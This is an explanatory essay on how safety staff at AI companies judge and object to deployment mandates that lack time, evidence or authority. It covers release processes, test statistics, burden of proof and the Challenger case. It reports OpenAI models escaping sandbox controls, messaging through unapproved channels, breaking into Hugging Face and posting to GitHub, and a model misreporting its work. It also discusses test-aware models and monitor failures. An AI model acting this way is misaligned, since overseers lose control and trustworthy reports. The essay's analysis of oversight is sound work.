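# How safety staff at AI companies object to deployments they lack the resources or evidence to clear

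## How a model is cleared for release and where safety staff stand

Companies that build large AI models employ safety staff to find out whether those models are safe enough to use. These staff test what a model can do, try to break its safeguards, watch how it behaves in training and report the risks. The company's leadership then decides whether and when the model moves to its next stage. It may give the staff a deployment mandate, an instruction to have the model ready by a set date for release, for use by employees or for more training. An underresourced mandate is one whose date or scope leaves too little time, staff, computing power, access or evidence for the safety judgement it requires. Staff who receive one must either clear the model regardless or object.

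Few outsiders could catch what safety staff miss. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that most testing of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still took place inside the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that this cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to a model before release.

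### From training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful example. Models like it first learn from a very large body of text, then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and earn rewards for passing them. While a model is still in training, safety staff monitor the process and test intermediate versions.

Capability tests measure how much damage a model could do without safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a safety framework, the general term for a published policy that ties these results to required safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a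 model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

In early August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's reasons, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), were that testing was unfinished and the early results were too strong to exclude the possibility. In response, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

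Staff also test the safeguards through red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's protections with misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questioning. This can take a long time. More than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o, an earlier model, and had access to versions of it for several months before launch, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Passing these tests is not conclusive. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper described by Kumari that tests built on single questions can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

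The results go into two reports, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads both. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the risk that remains despite the safeguards and recommends to leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and so controls the release date. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and has been able to delay a release since 2024, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

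A developer publishes a safety report, called a system card, alongside a model's release. It describes the tests, their results and the safeguards, and it is the main document outsiders can use to judge the safety staff's work. But the company controls what goes into it, and outsiders see it only after leadership has decided to release the model.

Parts of this outline may be out of date. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether every model goes to the group.

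The process can stop a release. In late September OpenAI dropped its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, over concerns that researchers had raised in internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained in a Wall Street Journal report (quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*) that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Customers would also notice these defects, and chief executive Sam Altman treated the cancellation as a normal product decision. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a model pleases customers and worries only the safety staff.

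### Internal use and further training

In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used "deployment" to mean the various ways of releasing a technology "for external impact". The company now distinguishes three stages: research, in which it trains and tests a model inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

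The reason for the change is that a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Researchers often test versions without the usual guardrails, and employees connect models to code and company systems. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the danger to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground. A less visible risk is that a model that writes much of a company's research code could distort the experiments researchers use to judge its successors.

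In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that had been told to report only through the messaging service Slack found a way to post on public pages of the code-sharing site GitHub. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI paused internal use of the model, fixed the weaknesses and then resumed limited use. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after publicising the same model's mathematical results. Because the model had not been released, it had no system card, so outsiders depended on OpenAI to decide when to disclose the incident.

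The law adds few requirements at this stage. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but Transformer found that neither sets a minimum standard for what the safeguards must achieve.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for all research in which a model acts as an agent, meaning that it carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

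Some staff doubt that companies should go any further with their strongest unreleased models. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) used more than two dozen unnamed sources to describe debates around OpenAI and Anthropic about keeping future models for internal use, or not training new ones. Several sources feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI pointed to new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. If that is right, a company that keeps a model internal has to judge its safety earlier, and there is no public judgement.

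In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, exchanged messages through unapproved channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 20 September, a configuration error let a model in training reach the internet again. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

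### Whom safety staff answer to and what they see

AI companies pay the safety staff who assess their models. After OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, the company placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that research chief Mark Chen defended the change by saying safety engineers would have a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. His argument is serious, because a safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can change very little. But the arrangement also makes one executive responsible for both the research and the safety work that may delay it.

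Glaese said in August that researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines also propose making research managers in charge of a training run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

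The people in these posts change often. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that two heads of OpenAI's preparedness team, the group then responsible for catastrophic risks, left the role between July 2024 and April 2025. Leadership of the advisory group rotates yearly, which a spokesperson defended as balancing continuity with fresh perspectives.

Safety staff have standing because they work closely with the evidence. Leaders receive reports and a recommendation, while the person who ran the tests has read the transcripts and knows which tests were never run. Staff also receive the first warning during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how automated monitors at OpenAI inspect a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use, then alert human responders.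 An evaluator's view can also be incomplete, because executives have information the evaluator may not have, such as results from other teams or promises to customers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that in late May, before the breach, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI added that some of the signals look clearer in hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Outside confirmation is limited. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical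 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

In September, monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the first detection. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as acknowledging "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

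Outside assessors may narrow the gap. In November 2026, four organisations signed agreements to examine OpenAI's models with access to internal material and researchers. According to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

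### Six ways to respond

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the responses open to someone in this position. A company plans to release a coding model on Friday. Ruth, an evaluator, must confirm that the company's monitoring catches every attempt by the model to switch off security settings. She planned twelve tests but had enough computing time for only five, and the monitoring failed in one of them.

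Ruth tells her manager, and writes in the launch document, that five tests cannot support the claim. This is internal dissent, which means disagreeing with a decision and saying so to people inside the organisation. Her manager keeps the launch date. Ruth then escalates the unresolved objection by taking it to the chair of the company's advisory group, who has more authority over the release.

The chair still wants Ruth's sign-off, a recorded statement by a responsible person that the model meets the conditions for its next stage. Ruth declines to give it. Refusal to sign off means withholding that statement, not just disagreeing with the decision, since plenty of people disagree and sign anyway. Whether her refusal delays the launch depends on the company's rules. If they don't require her signature in particular, a colleague can sign on Thursday night and the model can still launch on Friday.

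Then she reads the draft system card, which falsely lists twelve tests as completed. She reports this to the company's compliance office, or to a regulator with power over the company. This is whistleblowing, which means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The false entry makes her case easier to classify, but reporting the danger alone would also have been whistleblowing.

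If she instead sends the test logs to a friend at another company who has no role in the matter, she is leaking, which means releasing confidential material to outsiders without permission. The two categories can overlap, since a document passed to a regulator may break a company's rules and still expose a danger, and outsiders can find them hard to tell apart. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on handling information. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*, they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation that was helping to analyse OpenAI's models. Neither the organisation nor the material is publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three were reporting a danger, collaborating too freely or doing something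 else.

Ruth can also resign and give her objection as the reason. If she cites family commitments instead, her colleagues may never learn that she objected. Either way, she loses access to the logs, and someone else takes over the seven tests that were never run.

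## What makes a deployment mandate underresourced

Ruth had computing time for five of her twelve tests. Suppose her company pays for the other seven and the monitoring passes all of them. She still cannot sign, because she must confirm that the monitoring catches every attempt to switch off security settings, and it has already missed one. She needed a repaired monitor or permission to make a weaker claim, though computing time was the obvious thing to ask for.

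Staff can get what they ask for and still be unable to clear the model, so before asking, they need to work out whether they lack resources, evidence or authority.

### Resources, evidence and authority

A resource gap is a shortage of time, staff, computing power or access for the work behind a safety judgement. It usually leaves tests undone, but it can also occur when testing is complete. OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026 expect staff to pause a model's activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company might thoroughly test a model monitored this way, then schedule its launch for a holiday weekend when nobody is on call. The evidence would be good, and the head of safety may even have the power to delay the launch, but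 the safeguard would depend on people who are not there. Staff should ask for an on-call rota or a later date, since more tests would not help.

Access is the easiest of these shortages to overlook. A team may have weeks to work and plenty of hardware but be able to test only an early version of the model, or see only its answers and not its reasoning.

An evidence gap exists when nobody has run the relevant tests, or when the tests cannot settle the question. Teams often skip tests because they lack time or hardware, but a well-funded team can have an evidence gap too. It might spend months checking whether a model would sabotage its monitors, and then find that the model recognises the tests and behaves well during them. The team then needs a different test, because repeating the same ones will not help. Until it has one, the company can limit what the model is able to do. OpenAI did something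 similar in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security quotes the company as saying that it was using smaller training runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

An authority gap exists when someone is responsible for a safety result but has no power over the date or scope that determines it. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the report, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no extra security measures in response.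 The Hugging Face breach happened afterward, though the report does not establish that better monitoring would have prevented it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. But these employees had already reached the executives. They had no power over the schedule, and more testing would not have given them any. Someone in their position can ask for the power to delay, or ask the executive who sets the date to accept the risk in writing.

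A team with ample time and a full set of results can reach a sound judgement even if somebody else picks the date, so a lack of authority does not by itself make a mandate underresourced. But when staff are also short of time or evidence, they can't correct the shortage themselves without that authority.

### What a smaller number of tests can show

A team can sometimes easily calculate how much certainty it loses when its test programme is cut. Suppose it gives a model *n* independent tasks and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the team would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

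Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 3% |

A manager who cuts the programme from 3,000 runs to 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, the team could previously rule out anything above about 1,000 failures a day, but now it can rule out only totals above about 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, and cutting the runs does not change it.

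The last column matters more for a team that is looking for a particular flaw. If the flaw causes one failure in every 1,000 tasks, the team will almost always find it with 3,000 runs but will miss it about three times in four with 300. When the team misses it, the launch document will truthfully list no observed failures, just as it would for a model without the flaw.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. A team might reach 3,000 runs by repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each. If failure depends mostly on the scenario, the team has closer to 30 independent runs, and the bound is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the team recognises every failure. If the grading software misses half of the failures, the bound doubles.

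The bound also applies only if real tasks come from the same mixture as the test tasks, and customers will find uses that nobody thought to test. Some of them will deliberately look for failures. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts against a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting through. If the test tasks were deliberately difficult, however, a clean record may be more reassuring than the bound implies.

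If a model recognises tests, running more of them doesn't fix the problem. Three thousand clean runs show how the model behaves when it has signs that it is being tested, but customers want to know how it behaves the rest of the time. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines recommended that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. With such thresholds, a team at least knows when a large number of clean runs is no longer reliable evidence.

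### Who has to prove what

The same test results can lead a company to launch a model or hold it back, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the company will tolerate one failure in 1,000 tasks, and the model has completed 300 runs without failing. Those runs rule out only failure rates above 1%, so they don't show that the model meets the company's limit. The model waits if the company has to show that it is safe, but launches if staff have to show that it is dangerous, because they have no failures to point to.

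The burden of proof also determines whether leadership can make a launch easier by cutting tests. It can when staff must prove danger, because testers are then less likely to catch a flawed model. But if the company must prove safety, cutting tests delays the launch, which gives executives a reason to pay for more testing.

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is the classic example. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA. The next morning was forecast to be unusually cold, and the engineers feared the cold would stop the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, from working properly. Thiokol first recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any previous launch. NASA's experts attacked the data, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation.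 The shuttle broke apart shortly after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had been asking since the previous summer for hard data on how the seals behaved in the cold, but he did not have it. A case study by the Online Ethics Center says NASA placed the burden of proof on those who thought it risky to fly, which Boisjoly had never seen before. It adds that Thiokol's management feared losing its position as NASA's only supplier of the boosters.

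NASA officials later defended themselves by saying that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. That criticism may have been fair, since the engineers could not prove that a cold launch was unsafe. But NASA could not prove that it was safe either, because no shuttle had flown with seals that cold. With so little data, the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case. Boisjoly had asked for resources months earlier and not received them, and the missing data weakened his case.

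The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also found that those who made the final decision did not know about the written recommendation, the recent history of problems with the O-rings, or the engineers' continuing opposition after their managers gave way. It thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. NASA had also grown used to damaged seals on earlier flights, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for propulsion, disagreed with the criticism. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers* quotes him telling reporters, "I do not view the process to be flawed."

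Safety cases put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to proceed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. A company does not have to prove that harm is impossible, which no amount of testing could show.

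A written safety case makes a shortage harder to hide than an ordinary launch checklist, which might contain only a tick beside the word "monitoring". Suppose the safety case claims that Ruth's coding model cannot switch off security settings without someone stopping it. This is true only if the monitor sees each attempt, recognises it and alerts a person who can intervene in time. The writer has to attach evidence for each of these steps, so if nobody has tested whether alerts reach the on-call engineer at night, the missing evidence is easy to see.

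OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would apply this approach to reinforcement learning. According to thezvi's outline, a safety case should include the risks that remain after all safeguards, along with dissenting views gathered through pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Another recommendation would reverse the burden of proof during training. IT之家 reports that if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically, without staff having to argue for stopping it.

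The proposals cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as the Indian Express points out. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers dismissed in October, had co-led the company's safety-cases programme, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

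Critics disagree about how much a company should have to prove. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objected that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks training should happen only if the company can guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that if this guarantee is hard to give, that is the company's problem. thezvi is less strict and would accept some expected damage if it were limited and the company could and did pay for it, but not if it might be catastrophic.

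The second position is easier to apply. Even 3,000 clean runs leave a possible failure rate of 0.1%, so requiring a literal guarantee would rule out almost any training. But the second position depends on knowing in advance how bad the damage could get, and for the most capable models, that is often what the tests were meant to establish.

OpenAI's leaders have since accepted the general principle. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They left open how to enforce this. If the company itself decides whether its proof is good enough, its executives can waive the requirement whenever a launch is late.

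### Disputes over time and computing power at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by leadership. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* attributes the claim to three people familiar with the matter. One of them said "We basically failed at the process" and complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

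A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a more favourable account. The tests took one week, which was enough to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed", according to the Post article carried by the Sun Journal. Futurism adds that the team had prepared with dry runs. The same person denied that the team had skimped on the tests but said that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" The Washington Examiner also quotes the person as admitting that this was "just not the best way to do it".

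OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Ayag reported for the news site Rappler that the company had human evaluators in different cities ready to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Both sides agree that the tests took a week and that the week was tight, but they disagree about whether it was enough. The dry runs count in OpenAI's favour, because a team that has rehearsed its procedure can do more in a week than one that is still working it out. Outside testers had also worked with versions of the model for months, although that was a separate exercise. To settle the disagreement, an outsider would need to know how many tests the team had planned, how many it finished and which result would have postponed the launch, but the published accounts do not include these details.

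If the preparedness team member is right, GPT-4o's launch was badly scheduled but the evidence was adequate, so the mandate was not underresourced. Stress is a reason to plan better next time, but it doesn't show that the team's judgement was unsound. The launch party is weak evidence too, since companies book venues early, but it does raise the question of whether a bad test result could have delayed the launch. If not, the safety team lacked the authority to delay it, however long the tests took.

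The Sun Journal text also cites William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders resigned in February 2024, three months before the GPT-4o launch, so his account supports the claim of a wider pattern but cannot confirm what happened that week. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment safety team, resigned days after the launch with a similar complaint.

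In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight sources, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary, adds that the sources described less thorough testing and fewer resources for reducing risks.

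When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. This does not answer the complaint, because a framework can describe what the company does with its test results without showing that staff had enough time to get them.

One defence of shorter testing is that automated tests can do in hours what people once did over weeks, and a team that has just tested a similar model can reuse some of that work. But some work can't be done much faster, such as reading long transcripts or having experts try to misuse a model. The number of days alone is therefore a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. The claim that testing had become less thorough is more serious than the claim that it had become shorter, but outsiders cannot check it without a list of the tests that staff dropped.

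The dispute over Superalignment was about computing power. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, in May 2024. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) listed the company's failure to provide the promised computing power among the problems facing Altman. Because the promise covered four years, OpenAI could in principle have supplied most of the computing power later if it had kept the team.

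Superalignment was a research team and did not clear models for release, so the broken promise did not itself leave a deployment mandate underresourced. It would affect evaluators later, because they rely on methods that researchers have had the time and hardware to develop. If nobody has developed a way to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions, an evaluator cannot make up for that in the week before a launch. Boisjoly was in a similar position, since no one could have produced his missing data on the night of the teleconference.

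Safety teams can also become underresourced without a budget cut. In July 2026 OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company was "training models at a much faster cadence" and its release cycles had become much shorter, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*. If the number of models doubles and the safety team stays the same size, each model gets half as much attention. Reorganisations make staffing hard to track from outside. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which the company disputes. The same people may be doing the same work in other departments, but outsiders can no longer count the staff of a single team.

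### When a limit is a defect

Testing always ends with some questions unanswered. A team that has done 3,000 test runs, for example, could ask for 30,000 to lower its upper bound on the failure rate to 0.01%. If such limits alone made a mandate underresourced, every release would qualify, and executives could reasonably ignore the term.

Limited testing becomes a defect when the company's claim needs more support than the tests can give. Suppose a model has completed 300 test runs without failing, which still leaves a failure rate of 1% possible. That rate is tolerable, and the testing sufficient, if the model drafts emails that a person reads before sending and a failure means an awkward sentence. If the same model can delete files on a hospital's servers, 1% is far too high, and a launch based on the same testing is underresourced.

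A company can therefore correct the defect by changing the launch instead of the tests. It might remove the model's ability to delete files, or release it first to a few customers whose activity staff can review. But the change has to be real. Telling users in the manual to check the model's work does little if the company sells the model as a way to avoid checking.

Executives can also hide a shortage of testing by relaxing the safety standard. If the company had set a tolerable failure rate of 0.1% and raises it to 1% in the week of the launch, 300 runs become enough. The change may be justified, for example if a new safeguard makes each failure less harmful. If the only reason is the launch date, the shortage remains. Companies should write down the tolerable rate and the planned tests before anyone knows how late the project will be.

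An unfinished test doesn't matter if no plausible result would change the decision. For example, evaluators can skip expert-level hacking tasks if a model can solve only 2 of 100 beginner-level ones, but not if it solves 95. GPT-4o's early results may have been weak enough for its testers to skip the harder tests, in which case a week could well have been enough. Astra's early results were too strong for its testers to skip them.

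The hardest case is a mandate to answer a question that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as whether a model that recognises tests would behave equally well outside them. Such a mandate is underresourced whatever the budget. A company can still proceed if its safety argument does not depend on the answer. OpenAI takes this approach in training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. That argument depends on the containment, which failed in July 2026. It also becomes much weaker after release, when the model has to work with customers' files and systems.

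Asking for two more weeks is then a mistake, because leadership may grant them and expect an answer. Staff do better to state what they could not assess. Apollo Research has agreed to do this at OpenAI. According to thezvi, a team of six will work there for four months and publish its limitations, including the questions it could not answer.

Delay has drawbacks too. InfoCom reports OpenAI's complaint that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards. An executive can reasonably weigh this and decide to launch after 300 runs. But the evaluator's statement should then give the bound as 1%, and the executive should sign for the decision to accept it.

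## Whether safety staff should object

Before Ruth told her manager that five tests could not support the claim, she had to decide whether to say anything. She expected the manager to keep the launch date and her colleagues to resent the extra work, so she might reasonably have wondered whether she had a duty to object.

The case for a duty has four premises:

1. Safety staff know things about a model that the people deciding on its release do not.
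2. Their sign-off makes the release more credible.
3. Objecting inside the company costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.
4. People who can help prevent serious harm at little cost should do so.

If all four premises are true, staff should object when they think a launch is unsafe, or when nobody has enough evidence to tell. Few people would reject the fourth premise outright, though they disagree about how much downside is too much. The other three are easier to dispute.

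### What staff know and what they sign

Ruth has seen the monitoring fail, but executives may know that the first customers will be ten firms with their own monitoring, or that the new model replaces one with a worse fault. If she knew this too, she might agree to the launch.

This may be a good reason for the executive to overrule Ruth, but she should still speak up, because the executive can't weigh a failed test without hearing about it. The NASA officials who approved the Challenger launch saw far more of the shuttle programme than Boisjoly did, but they didn't know about the written recommendation against launching. Ruth should be modest about her conclusion. She can report that the monitoring failed in one of five tests and ask what she might be missing, without insisting that the company cancel the launch.

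The company pays Ruth to advise its executives, which includes telling them when she objects. She would be doing that job badly if she left out unwelcome advice, even if the executives make the decision and are responsible for any risk they accept. Her signature is useful to the company because readers assume she would have withheld it if the evidence had been poor. If she signs regardless, they will be relying on a check that nobody made.

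Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, first opposed the Challenger launch, then approved it after a senior colleague told him to think like a manager. The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* describes him as making the correct judgement with his "engineering hat" on and the incorrect one with his "management hat" on. Companies need both kinds of judgement, but NASA had asked Thiokol for an engineering opinion, and after Lund changed his position, it received a business decision presented as an engineering opinion.

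The role objection does show that some people have a stronger duty than others. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues that people at different levels of a hierarchy have different power to counteract wrongdoing, and so different degrees of responsibility. A head of safety who signs for the whole model therefore has a stronger duty than a contractor who ran one test. Job titles matter less than this power. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), a reply to the philosopher Richard De George, argues that engineers have the same ethical responsibilities as any other employee in a similar position. By that standard, a product manager who reads and understands Ruth's logs has much the same reason to speak up as she does.

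### The cost of false alarms

Objecting to a launch may make later objections less effective. Executives soon learn to ignore an evaluator who objects to every launch, and they may then ignore her when her objection matters most.

Even an evaluator with perfect judgement can lose credibility by objecting. Suppose Ruth objects only to launches that carry a 2% chance of serious harm, and she is right about the risk each time. If the company overrules her on ten launches, there is an 82% chance that none of them causes serious harm. If none does, the executives will probably conclude that she worries too much.

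She can protect her credibility by giving her estimate and the reason for it. If she writes that there is "about a 2% chance of a serious breach", a launch that goes well does not prove her wrong. Her colleagues would need many launches to check such an estimate, so she should also predict things they can check sooner, such as how many of the seven missing tests the monitoring would pass. And she should separate the faults she only wants on record from those that would justify a delay.

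### Objecting in a company that is racing

Executives may answer that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. If they are right, a flawed launch now could be safer for the public than a better one next month. OpenAI complained that pausing its training put it at a disadvantage, which shows that companies feel this pressure.

The race argument, that a delay could let a less careful rival get ahead, concerns whether to delay. It doesn't justify hiding the weakness of the safety evidence from the person making that decision, who needs to know how risky the company's own model is before comparing it with a rival's. The argument is also easy to abuse, because every developer can describe the others as careless. Even when a rival is less careful, a two-week delay may not change who is ahead.

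In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research starts from a cautious standard, under which a developer keeps the chance of its AIs escaping in the first year of deployment below 1%, and below 5% even if the model tries hard to defeat the safeguards. He thinks competition will probably stop developers from meeting it. He then considers how staff might act at a hypothetical company in a great hurry, where ten employees worry seriously about misaligned models and everyone else pays lip service to the risk.

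The ten safety staff Shlegeris describes have little political capital and perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. They can stay only while the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them, so their safety measures must use few resources and not slow anyone else down. Shlegeris thinks they can still gather concrete evidence of risk, install safeguards and do alignment research, and he concludes that they could substantially reduce the danger.

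Commenters on the essay were less hopeful. One thought that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work, but conceded that the team might monitor internal use after the fact, and guessed that it would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power. Others warned that the company might keep the team away from its riskiest projects, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment. Another could hardly imagine a developer yielding to a rival, even a responsible one, partly because companies can't tell how far ahead their rivals are. That commenter suggested finding ways for a company to prove its lead without revealing its methods, and combining them with enforceable promises to yield.

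If Shlegeris is right about political capital, an objection can also harm the public. A team that fights over a minor flaw may lose the goodwill it needs to install a monitor, so it can sensibly let the flaw pass. But staff who save their influence for a more important launch may never use it, because there is always a more important one ahead. They can guard against this by writing down, before testing begins, which results would make them object. The evidence they gather is also of little use unless they show it to someone who can act on it.

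### De George and Davis on the duty to speak

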